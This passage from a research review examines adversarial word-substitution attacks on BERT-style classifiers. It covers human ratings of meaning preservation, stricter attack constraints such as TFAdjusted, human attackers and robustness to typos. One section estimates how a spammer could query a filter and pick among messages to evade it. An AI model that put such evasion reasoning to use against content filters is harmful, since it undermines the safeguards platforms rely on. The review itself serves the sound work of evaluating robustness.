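### Whether the meaning survives

Morris and colleagues took 100 altered texts that fooled the classifier from each combination of attack method and dataset, and collected ten ratings for each text on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw the original and altered versions side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated whether the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues proposed that an attack should average at least 4 ("agree").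 TextFooler averaged 3.28, slightly above 3 ("not sure"). GeneticAttack, an older program that repeatedly combines altered texts and keeps the most effective, averaged 2.70.

An average near the middle of the scale can cover very different texts. Among the ten random attacks on film reviews that Morris and colleagues print, one changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which seems harmless. Another changed a story "powerful enough" to make the screen sizzle to one "pompous enough" to do so, which is closer to an insult. The judges also disagreed about the same text, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer.

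Participants in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave TextFooler 2.47 on a scale where 2 meant that the altered text "somehow" kept the meaning and 3 that it "almost" did. Only two of the nine attacks scored higher. Both could change at most a fifth of the words, whereas the sampled TextFooler texts had up to two fifths of their words changed.

Hauser and colleagues asked workers to judge individual word replacements, 100 from each of four attacks. Workers saw each replacement highlighted in an 11-word fragment and rated how much they agreed that it kept the fragment's meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The average rating was above 5 for 24% of TextFooler's replacements, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

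Most attacks replace several words, so Hauser and colleagues needed a way to get from replacements to whole texts. They counted an altered text as meaning-preserving only if every replacement in it was acceptable. If *p*(valid) is the chance that a replacement is acceptable, and *p*(*i*) is the share of successful attacks that replace exactly *i* words, then

share of meaning-preserving attacks = sum over *i* of *p*(*i*) × *p*(valid)^*i*

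For TextFooler, *p*(valid) is 0.24, so an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of keeping the meaning. With two words, the chance is 0.24 × 0.24, or 5.8%, and with three it is about 1.4%. If 10% of successful attacks replaced one word, 20% replaced two and 70% replaced three, roughly 4.5% would keep the meaning (2.4% + 1.2% + 1.0%), and more than half of those would be attacks that replaced one word. Using the real distribution, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks keep the meaning. Their estimate was slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE.

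The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent, but Hauser and colleagues admit that they are not, which could change the result a great deal. Suppose 100 altered reviews have three replacements each, and 72 of the 300 replacements are acceptable. If the acceptable ones are scattered at random, only one or two reviews will keep their meaning, compared with 24 if they are all in the same reviews. Some clustering seems likely, because a review that BERT was already unsure about may need only mild changes.

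Hauser and colleagues reply that their estimate is probably too generous, because TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE choose the last replacement for its similarity to the original, so it tends to be milder than the earlier ones. Uneven quality does lower the chance that every replacement in a text is acceptable. If the last of three replacements has a 40% chance of being acceptable and the others 16% each, the average is still 24%, but the chance that all three pass falls from 1.4% to 1.0%. However, when an attack replaces only one word, that word is also the last, so its chance may be better than 24%. These attacks contribute most to the total, so this part of the reply is not very convincing. Hauser and colleagues also assume that people judge a text with several changes more harshly, even when each change would be acceptable by itself, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

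In the sample, 24 of 100 replacements were acceptable, so the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 33%, which would put the figure for three replacements between 0.5% and 3.7%. Rejecting a 40-word review over one poor synonym is also a severe standard. The figure of 4% is therefore too precise and may well be too low. But when Morris and colleagues asked judges about whole texts, without any formula, the judges did not agree on average that TextFooler keeps the meaning either.

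### Why so many substitutes are wrong

Word-substitution attacks depend on having real synonyms to choose from. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked whether the attacks have them, starting with PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet but ignores the sense in which a word is used. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" expresses a good opinion, and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". But PWWS may also choose "urge", a synonym for "recommend" in the sense of pushing for something.

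Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news stories that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT classifier. Of the 26,600 replacements, only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word as the story used it. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense.

Software picked the sense of each original word in this analysis, and a wrong pick could make a good synonym count as a mismatch. But human ratings suggest that the analysis is broadly right. When Hauser and colleagues showed workers PWWS's word pairs without context, the average rating was 3.83 out of 7, almost the same as TextFooler's. In context, PWWS's rating fell to 2.70, while TextFooler's fell only to 3.47. Synonyms for the wrong sense would produce this pattern, because the mismatch is visible only in context.

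For the other attacks, Chiang and Lee looked at the candidate words instead of the finished replacements. They took words that TextFooler had replaced in news stories and listed each word's 30 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms for the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms for another sense and 1.55 were other forms of the word. The remaining 27 had no link to the original word in WordNet. BERT's own suggestions included even fewer synonyms for the right sense, with 0.14 in 30 when the original word was in its input and 0.08 when it wasn't. They also included an occasional antonym.

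A word missing from WordNet's list of synonyms may still be a good substitute. Chiang and Lee argue that a substitute must at least be a listed synonym, but they didn't have people rate the unlisted words. Hauser and colleagues' ratings suggest this rule may be too strict. Only about 4% of the candidates from counter-fitted vectors were WordNet synonyms of any sense, yet people accepted 24% of TextFooler's final replacements. TextFooler's filters may explain part of this gap by removing the worst candidates, but people probably also accept many words that WordNet leaves out. The rule can also be too lenient, because a synonym listed for the right sense may still sound wrong in the sentence.

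Chiang and Lee found that the filters catch only some kinds of bad candidates. They measured how well word-vector similarity separates synonyms for the right sense from other words, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against synonyms for the wrong sense. The sentence encoder did no better. Replacing words with antonyms lowered its similarity score about as little as replacing them with synonyms, presumably because most of the sentence was unchanged. This helps explain why BAE got the worst human ratings of the four attacks Hauser and colleagues tested, although it had the strictest sentence check.

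### How the question changes the answer

The studies' results on meaning differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Jin and colleagues asked about similarity and scored the answers from 0 to 1. The other scales can be rescaled so that the lowest possible answer is 0 and the highest is 1. TextFooler's average for short film reviews is then 0.91 in the study by Jin and colleagues and 0.59 in the study by Morris and colleagues. Its average is 0.49 in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and 0.41 for the single replacements that Hauser and colleagues showed in context.

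Morris and colleagues argue that asking people how "similar" two sentences are inflates the ratings of attacks that change only a few words. Texts that share nearly all their words, such as "a summer's day" and "a winter's day", look alike even when they mean different things, so these attacks get good ratings almost automatically. Mechanical Turk's ready-made questionnaire asks this question, and Morris and colleagues warn that it favors such attacks.

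Workers can misunderstand a question about whether a text keeps its meaning. In a first trial, Hauser and colleagues were surprised that many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. These workers had apparently judged whether both words fit the same context. Hauser and colleagues added a note with this example, mixed test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" in with the real ones, and rejected workers who gave strange answers to the test pairs.

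What the judges see probably matters too. Someone comparing two long documents may not look for the differences, while someone shown an 11-word fragment with one word highlighted will focus on that word. But the texts, targets and scale labels also differed between the studies, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.41 can't all be due to the wording of the question. Separating these effects would require figures for the same texts under both questions, which Morris and colleagues don't give.

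To check that an altered text still carries the same message, asking people whether the meaning has changed is clearly better than asking how similar the two texts are. Whether to highlight the changes is harder to judge. Highlighting makes people notice real changes of meaning, but it may also make them object to differences that no ordinary reader would care about.

### Grammar

Morris and colleagues ran the altered texts through LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. It found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. For TextFooler, the share was 28% on short film reviews and 61% on business reviews, which are longer and give the attack more chances to introduce a mistake. Many of the errors are ones people rarely make. Across 3,115 pairs of texts from both attacks, mistakes like "a grates, lanky flick", with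 "a" before a plural, rose from 20 in the originals to 294 in the altered versions, and mistakes like "i can't compares" rose from 25 to 328.

The real share of ungrammatical texts is probably higher. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. It is especially weak at detecting wrong verb forms, which word substitution often introduces.

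In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people who compared TextFooler's texts with the originals saw new errors in 50.5% of the altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that people were less suspicious of altered texts that seemed to contain errors (44.6%) than of those that seemed correct (73.0%), and conclude that bad grammar doesn't make a text look unnatural. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis took "yes" to mean that there were errors, the two figures are swapped, and people were more suspicious of bad grammar, as one would expect.

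Such a mix-up would also explain why the rankings of BERT-Attack and CLARE reversed. When people read the altered texts alone, BERT-Attack apparently had the fewest errors of the nine attacks and CLARE the most, but when they compared the texts with the originals, BERT-Attack had added the most errors and CLARE the fewest.

### Whether readers notice

To test non-suspicion, Morris and colleagues showed workers equal numbers of original film reviews and TextFooler's altered versions, and asked whether each text was real or computer-altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified altered reviews 57% of the time and wrongly labelled originals as altered 18.6% of the time. They therefore took altered reviews for real 43% of the time, which is a lot for readers who had been told to look for alterations.

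A reader's suspicion would be weaker evidence of alteration if altered reviews were rare. If 100 reviews in 10,000 were altered and readers judged them at the same rates, they would suspect 57 of the altered reviews and about 1,840 of the genuine ones, so only 3% of their suspicions would be correct.

Dyrmishi and colleagues got similar figures. Their judges suspected 60.3% of altered texts across the nine attacks, 61.5% of TextFooler's and 21.4% of the originals. However, the TextFooler texts in their sample were more heavily altered than the attack normally produces, because the researchers tried to cover every level of alteration up to 40% of the words. More than three quarters of the judgements on TextFooler's texts concerned ones with over a fifth of the words changed, whereas the average in the original tests on reviews was between 6% and 17%. Suspicion rose with the share of words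 changed, so 61.5% may be too high for typical texts, though probably not by much, since Morris and colleagues found 57% in a random sample.

People suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear.

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale. Workers rated film reviews from 1 ("very confident" that a person had written the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer had altered it). Originals averaged 2.05 and TextFooler's versions 2.24, a difference that just missed statistical significance. BAE's versions averaged 2.68, and versions from an attack that introduces typos averaged 2.55. All four averages were on the human side of the scale's midpoint of 3.

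The share of "suspicious" texts in such data depends on the cut-off. People suspected 27% of the altered texts if only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, and 71% if every rating above 1 counts. Tonni and colleagues note that the higher figure is closer to the 60.3% found by Dyrmishi and colleagues. But the same cut-off makes 61% of the original texts suspicious too, while participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected only 21.4% of the originals. The gap between altered and original texts is a better measure. For TextFooler, it is about four points under either cut-off, compared with 40 points in the earlier study.

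It isn't clear why the gap is so much smaller. In Tonni and colleagues' survey, four fifths of the texts were altered, which may have made odd phrasing seem normal. When they told workers in a smaller survey that most of the texts were altered, the average score for originals rose to 2.42, higher than TextFooler's average without the warning. Workers also often disagreed. Of the 315 texts that three workers each rated, only 43 got the same score from all three.

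Examples from the data of Morris and colleagues, which Tonni and colleagues reprint, show how much the altered texts vary in how natural they look. One review said that a director "has created a beautiful canvas" and that an actor "proves" his talent. TextFooler changed these phrases to "has fabricated a sumptuous canvas" and "testifies". Six judges in ten suspected the altered review, and none suspected the original. In another review, TextFooler changed "something really rather special" to "something really rather singular", and one judge in ten suspected each version.

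Awkward phrasing may also be easier to fix than lost meaning. Tonni and colleagues trained a program to predict how suspicious people would find a text, and made TextFooler reject texts that scored too high. They tested this on 23 reviews that ordinary TextFooler had altered particularly badly. For 18 of them, most judges thought the new version looked more like human writing. The same three researchers report in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025) that further constraints prevent especially odd texts. The test on the 23 reviews measured only how human the texts looked, which may not show whether they kept their meaning. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, BAE's texts were among the least suspicious of the nine attacks but tied for the worst at keeping the label.

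## How many attacks succeed under stricter rules

TextFooler's high success rates depend partly on word substitutions that change a text's meaning. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters until people agreed, on average, that the altered texts kept the original meaning. Against BERT, the success rate fell from 85% or more to between 5% and 15%.

### The same search with closer synonyms

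The stricter attack, TFAdjusted, ranks words and tries replacements as TextFooler does, but rejects far more of them. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the vectors for the old and new words, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. The vectors for the original and altered sentences must have a similarity of at least 0.98. This threshold isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.878 because TFAdjusted uses a different encoder, a version of BERT trained to judge similarity. TFAdjusted also uses the grammar checker LanguageTool to reject replacements that introduce errors.

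Morris and colleagues based both similarity thresholds on human ratings. They chose 0.9 for words after workers rated whether replacing one word in a pair with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. For sentences, they generated texts at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, judges agreed on average that the texts kept their meaning.

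The table shows attack success rates against BERT. Like SNLI, MNLI consists of sentence pairs, but it draws them from a wider range of sources. The last three columns come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one rule at a time and keeps the others.

| Test set | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Without the word rule | Without the sentence rule | Without the grammar rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
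| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The word rule accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack on long film reviews succeeds slightly more often than TextFooler, even with the other two rules in force. The grammar rule barely lowers the rate further, probably because most ungrammatical candidates also fail one of the similarity rules.

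The altered texts improved under the stricter rules. On the five-point scale for preserved meaning, the average rose from 3.41 to 4.06 for long film reviews, from 3.37 to 4.18 for short ones and from 3.05 to 3.94 for business reviews. People asked to tell altered short film reviews from real ones were right 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2% for TextFooler's versions. LanguageTool found no new grammatical errors, but the rules excluded any text in which it did, so this result is little evidence about errors it can't detect.

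To test whether TFAdjusted fails because its search is too limited, Morris and colleagues combined its strict rules with GeneticAttack's much more thorough search. On short film reviews, the success rate rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, although the number of queries per review rose from 27 to 4,432.

Ranking the words takes about 20 of the 27 queries, which leaves about seven for trying substitutions. In the same comparison, TextFooler's usual rules led to 77 queries, or about 57 substitutions, and a success rate of 91.1%. So the strict rules left the search with roughly an eighth as many substitutions, and it succeeded roughly an eighth as often. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that a good synonym may be about as likely to fool BERT as a bad one, and that TFAdjusted mostly fails because English has far fewer good synonyms, which leaves it few permitted words to try.

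TextFooler flipped BERT's classification of nine out of ten random film reviews, while TFAdjusted flipped only one of the same ten. That review credits a film with "some clever bits" but calls it only partly satisfying. TextFooler changed "bits" to "smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed it to "traits", which is slightly odd but hard to object to. BERT had been only 60.8% confident that the original was negative, so the review was already near the borderline.

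### Acceptable swaps below the threshold

Hauser and colleagues object to choosing a threshold by the average rating. In their data on 400 replacements, people accepted a larger share as word similarity rose, but they also accepted some replacements with similarity well below 0.9. To take an invented example, if people would accept 80 of the 100 candidates above the threshold and 200 of the 1,000 below it, the threshold would admit mostly good texts but discard 200 of the 280 acceptable replacements.

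If so, TFAdjusted's success rate underestimates how often an acceptable alteration exists. There is a smaller error in the other direction, because even with an average rating of about 4, people may have thought that some texts had changed in meaning.

Hauser and colleagues also tried thresholds between TextFooler's and TFAdjusted's. In most of these runs, they stopped the texts from drifting by comparing each new version with the original. They tested news stories and Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words.

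| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Compared with | Success rate, AG's News | Success rate, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | – | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Removing the sentence check from the released TextFooler raises the attack success rate by only one to four points, so the check blocks few attacks. When the same check, with the same threshold, compares the altered text with the original, the success rate falls to 25% on news and 49% on Yelp. Much of TextFooler's published success therefore depends on an implementation detail that its designers may not have intended.

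This seems to conflict with the ablation by Morris and colleagues, in which the word rule mattered most. Without that rule, their attack still succeeded 74.6% of the time on Yelp, even with a sentence threshold of 0.98. The two studies used different sentence encoders, and Hauser and colleagues used shorter reviews, in which one replaced word makes up a larger part of the text. Either difference could explain why the sentence check had more effect in the study by Hauser and colleagues.

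The intermediate results don't establish a true success rate, because Hauser and colleagues didn't have anyone evaluate the texts these adjusted attacks produced. They also say that the thresholds are not particularly strict. The 25% and 49% figures therefore probably include many poor texts, but the success rate for acceptable alterations could still be higher than TFAdjusted's.

Some of the remaining weakness is also easy to remove. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of its training texts in which they replaced important words with random neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors. At thresholds of 0.7 and 0.90, this lowered the attack success rate from 11.6% to 7.1% on news and from 25.2% to 7.8% on Yelp.

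### Word swaps by people

Similarity scores are a poor substitute for a writer's judgement, so another approach is to let people choose the words. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, recruited 43 workers on Mechanical Turk to attack RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT with more pre-training. RoBERTa classified 93.8% of long film reviews correctly.

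Each worker first practised on easier tasks, then received four reviews and tried to change the classifier's prediction by replacing single words. Workers could not add or delete words, and were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change, they saw the classifier's new prediction and confidence. The interface also highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier, and workers could undo changes. They had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes before moving on to the next review.

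The workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the 170 reviews. In an earlier practice round without the rules on meaning and grammar, their success rate was 86%. Researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the workers on the full task.

A separate group of people then judged the texts. Some rated sentiment from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), with an average of at least three raters per text, and others rated how natural the texts sounded. A text counted as sentiment-preserving if its average sentiment rating was on the same side of 3 as the original label. The table compares the workers with programs that attacked the same reviews. One program, SememePSO, was not in the earlier comparisons. It takes its candidates from a dictionary that breaks words into basic units of meaning. The third column is the product of the first two, and it is approximate because the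 researchers left out texts with an average of exactly 3.

| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Successes that kept their sentiment | Both, as a share of all reviews | Altered texts with added grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 34.7% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 56.5% |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 37.1% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 92.4% |
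| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% | 22.4% |

The often-quoted figure of about half overstates what people achieved. In 42% of their successes, other readers no longer saw the original sentiment, so the classifier may well have been right to change its answer. This is perhaps unsurprising, since workers could watch the confidence score and lower it by toning down the opinion. Among the texts that kept their sentiment, the workers' versions lost half a point of naturalness compared with the originals and TextFooler's lost 0.67, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

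People needed an average of 10.9 queries per successful attack that preserved sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for SememePSO. But the count for people leaves out the queries used to produce the highlighting, about one per word. For a 200-word review, that would add about 200 queries and make the gap between people and TextFooler much narrower. The workers also took nearly two hours on average for four reviews.

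The experiment shows that natural-sounding adversarial examples exist and that people can find them without a program that tries thousands of combinations. For about 28% of the reviews, an ordinary person found word swaps that changed the classifier's answer but not readers' impression of whether the review was favourable. Because the experiment used only 170 reviews, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 35%. Participants also had a limited number of attempts, so such word swaps may exist for more of the reviews.

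The judges rated only sentiment and naturalness, so their ratings don't show that these texts preserve meaning. One review complained about big stars appearing in one of "the dullest movies" the writer had ever seen. A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind". Calling a film simple is different from calling it dull, but readers still found the review strongly negative and almost as natural as before.

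*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), a follow-up analysis of the sentiment-preserving texts, measured how similar the workers' replacements were to the original words. In successful attacks, the average similarity was 0.48. This is higher than TextFooler's 0.42, but so far below 0.9 that TFAdjusted would have rejected nearly all of the replacements. The result could support Hauser and colleagues' objection, since the workers had been told to preserve meaning. A defender of the strict rule could answer that it should reject swaps such as "simplest" for "dullest". Ratings of how well the workers' texts preserved meaning would help to settle this, but the study didn't collect them.

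The workers also chose more common words than TextFooler did. On average, their successful replacements were about 1.6 times rarer in the classifier's training texts than the words they replaced, compared with about 12 times for TextFooler. Hauser and colleagues had also found that TextFooler used rare words when attacking news stories, where the median original word occurred 736 times in the training set and the median replacement 18 times. A classifier can't be expected to handle a word well if it hardly ever appears in the training texts. Rare words explain less of the workers' success, so their texts are better evidence of errors on normal English.

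### What human checking removed from a benchmark

Researchers can also run the ordinary attacks and have people remove the bad texts afterwards, rather than tightening the rules in advance. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE* to build a benchmark, a standard test set for comparing models. They took texts from five tasks in GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests, and altered them with many attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack. They report that around 90% of the altered texts either changed the original meaning or misled human readers too.

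That summary is misleading because automatic filters removed most of the rejected texts before anyone read them. The filters removed every text that failed to fool two other models, and every word-level attack that had changed more than 15% of the words. A text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be faithful to the original. Five people then labelled each remaining text, and it was kept only if at least four of them chose the original label.

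For TextFooler's attacks on film reviews, 100 successful texts went through these stages as follows:

- 64 failed to fool the other models.
- 11 had too many changed words.
- 11 failed to get four matching labels from the five readers.
- 5 got a clear majority for a different label.
- 9 remained.

People therefore rejected 16 of the 25 texts they saw, or 64%. Across the five word-level attacks, the average share rejected was between 54% and 71%, depending on the task. These averages are well below 90%, but they are still majorities, even though people checked only the label and the most heavily altered texts had already been removed.

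The test was also hard to pass. Before the main task, qualified workers labelled 89.2% of unaltered film reviews correctly. If their mistakes were independent, a rule that at least four of five workers must give the right label would reject about 9% of unaltered reviews. For MNLI, where workers were right 80.4% of the time, it would reject about 25% of unaltered texts. Some of the texts that people rejected were probably ambiguous before they were altered.

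After all the filtering, TextFooler's success rate on film reviews was 9.0%, down from 95.4%, and on the other four tasks it was between 1.6% and 8.1%. Much of the fall came from the requirement to fool several models, so the similarity to TFAdjusted's figures is largely a coincidence. Still, some errors survived a strict check of the label and were not specific to one model. A separately trained large BERT model averaged only 42% accuracy on the TextFooler texts in the finished benchmark.

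In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (2023), Chen, Gao and colleagues had people check attack texts without first applying such filters. The annotators accepted 25.5% of the texts from an attack that uses a language model's suggestions, 20.0% from one that uses synonyms and 31.5% from one that introduces typos. The researchers also argue against using one similarity threshold for every kind of attack. A review with "chancs" for "chances" may score badly on similarity, although any reader can understand it.

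### What 5% to 15% means at scale

TFAdjusted's success rate, like that of any attack, measures the share of correctly classified texts that can be reworded so the classifier gets them wrong, not the share of incoming texts it misclassifies. Suppose a filter handles a million texts a day and classifies 900,000 of them correctly. At a success rate of 5% to 15%, between 45,000 and 135,000 of those 900,000 texts have a version with nearly the same wording that the filter would get wrong. Those versions cause errors only if someone writes them, while the filter makes its 100,000 ordinary mistakes either way.

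Someone who rewords a text may still not produce a version that the model misclassifies. In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues generated at least 100 altered versions of each text by several methods, including fixed rules that did not use the model's answers. In one rule-based test on RoBERTa, with the smallest alterations, the model correctly classified 90.1% of the altered versions, compared with 95.3% of the original texts. But it classified every version correctly for only 35.5% of the texts. An attack success rate corresponds to this second measure.

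How much the low success rate hinders someone trying to get past the filter depends on how free they are to choose the message. A sender who must deliver one particular message almost word for word will usually fail, since the search finds no working version for 85% to 95% of texts. But a spammer may be willing to send any of 20 different messages. If each has a 10% chance of having a version that works, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. At 27 queries per message, searching all 20 would take about 540 queries, though longer messages would need more. The spammer could then send the successful version a million times.

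This calculation assumes that the filter returns a confidence score for each query and doesn't block a message after receiving it a few thousand times. It also uses a success rate from film reviews, and none of TFAdjusted's five test sets contains spam or abuse.

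## How often ordinary text triggers the same failure

An attack success rate describes the worst case among a text's possible wordings. Without an attacker, the relevant measure is the average case, or the chance that the wording an author happens to choose fools the classifier.

In an invented example, a review has five replaceable words, each with ten acceptable substitutes. Counting the original word, there are 11 options in each position, so the review has 11⁵ = 161,051 versions. If one version in 1,000 fools the classifier, a random rewrite will rarely do so, but a search could find any of about 161 versions that do.

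A search doesn't have to try every version of the text. A greedy program like TextFooler needs about five queries to rank the words and at most 50 to test the substitutes. Fifty versions picked at random would include one that fools the classifier only about 5% of the time, but the program uses the confidence score from each query to choose its next step.

The attack success rate also can't be converted into an average failure rate. A classifier that gets 0.1% of random rewrites wrong could have an attack success rate of 100% or 0.1%, depending on how the errors are distributed. If every review has 161 versions that fool the classifier, a perfect search succeeds on 100% of reviews. If one review in 1,000 is misclassified in every version and the rest in none, the search succeeds on 0.1% of reviews.

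### Random words and random rewrites

Jin and colleagues came closer to testing the average case when they removed TextFooler's word ranking. This version randomly chose which words to change, but changed the same share of words. The success rates in the table are calculated from the accuracies.

| Test set | BERT's accuracy before | After, ranked words | After, random words | Success rate, ranked | Success rate, random |
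|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% | 86.6% | 20.6% |
| News by topic (AG's News) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 86.7% | 14.2% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 95.5% | 33.8% |

Even the figures for random words are higher than accidental changes would produce, because the program still chose each replacement to mislead BERT. Some of the flipped answers, especially on SNLI, are also probably not errors.

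A defence that Hauser and colleagues tested comes closer to random rewording. A program makes eight copies of each text and, in each copy, replaces 40% of the words, leaving stop words alone. Each replacement is chosen at random from words whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original word's vector. BERT scores each copy, and the program adds up the raw scores and picks the class with the highest total.

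On unattacked texts, this procedure lowered the accuracy of an otherwise unchanged BERT from 94.57% to 87.89% on AG's News and from 97.31% to 94.50% on Yelp reviews. Those losses are modest for such drastic rewriting, in which many replacements were hardly synonyms. BERT would probably do worse on a single random copy, though, because adding up eight scores cancels some errors.

On attacked texts, the same procedure usually restored the right answer. TextFooler's success rate fell from 84.99% to 10.32% on AG's News and from 90.47% to 6.07% on Yelp. An attacked news story contains nine or ten substituted words, and the procedure replaces about four of them again in each copy, along with many of the untouched words. The vote would fail if BERT misclassified most of these copies. The fooling texts therefore seem fairly isolated, with most nearby versions classified correctly, as in the invented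 example.

The value of the defence depends on how common attacks are. On AG's News, it lowers accuracy by nearly seven points on unaltered stories and raises it by about 70 points on stories that TextFooler has altered. It would therefore reduce total errors only if attackers had altered more than about 9% of the stories. When Hauser and colleagues first trained BERT on randomly altered copies of its training texts, accuracy with the vote was 93.84% on unaltered news, and TextFooler's success rate was 3.93%. The break-even point then drops to about 1%.

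These calculations assume that the attacker doesn't adapt. TextFooler attacked BERT without the vote, and Hauser and colleagues then applied the vote to the finished texts. They acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system, including the vote, but they didn't test this. They expect such an attack to remain difficult because the search would be much less reliable at finding the right words. This is plausible, since the score for the same text would vary from one query to the next and obscure the small differences that guide the search. But random variation averages out over repeated measurements, so the vote may make the attack require more queries without preventing it. The 10.32% is therefore weak evidence about security.

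It is better evidence about whether the errors are isolated, because an attack used to test that should target plain BERT. An attack that beat the vote would have to find texts that BERT also gets wrong in most of their random rewrites. Those texts would be more worrying for ordinary use than TextFooler's, because a writer could much more easily produce one by accident.

### Misspellings and edits

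Neither Jin and colleagues nor the critics named so far measured how often texts like TextFooler's appear in real traffic, but BERT's ordinary error rate sets an upper limit. Before any attack, BERT misclassified 14.0% of the film reviews and 5.8% of the news stories in the test sets. The people who wrote these texts weren't trying to fool a classifier, so the figures already include any errors caused by accidentally misleading wording. Such wording probably accounts for a much smaller share, because mixed opinions and wrong labels cause errors too. The limit applies only to traffic that resembles the test sets, and real traffic may contain more typing errors or different subjects.

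*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) added typing errors to short film reviews that BERT classified with 92.9% accuracy. One typo in the word with the most influence on the answer cut accuracy to 69.0%, compared with 86.1% for a random word and 91.7% for the least influential word. The random-word test is the closest to accidental typing, but its result probably overstates the damage. The program tried several typos for each word, stopped if one changed the answer and otherwise kept the most damaging. With ten typos in random words, accuracy fell to 39.3%. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the program must have been selecting typos that pushed BERT towards the wrong answer.

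In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing one skill at a time with large numbers of simple examples. In one test, they swapped two neighbouring letters in tweets about airlines, without choosing the typos for their effect on the model. BERT's sentiment prediction changed in 5.2% of cases, not counting changes that moved the probability by 0.1 or less. They had trained BERT on film reviews, so the subject was unfamiliar as well.

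BERT did worse at deciding whether two questions ask the same thing, where a letter swap changed 18.2% of its answers. Replacing words with synonyms in real question pairs changed 13.1%. One replacement that caused an error was "organised" for "organized". The synonym test is probably the closest one here to an average-case version of TextFooler, since the synonyms weren't selected to mislead BERT. Its 13.1% rate is far below TextFooler's success rates but not negligible.

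Much of BERT's trouble with typos comes from how it splits words into pieces. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, "inspire" became "inspird", which BERT splits into "ins", "pi" and "rd". Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that changing a single character disturbs the sequence of pieces far more than dropping a whole word does. An extra letter often does less harm because the familiar pieces can survive, as in "robustnesss", which still begins with "robust" and "ness". Typos resemble TextFooler's rare replacement words in that both seldom appeared in BERT's training data.

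Artificial typos may be a poor guide to real ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that models respond differently to typos modelled on human mistakes than to naive random ones. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) used more than 40,000 typos that people had made on Wikipedia, but inserted them at a rate of 0.2, which is unrealistically high if it means one word in five.

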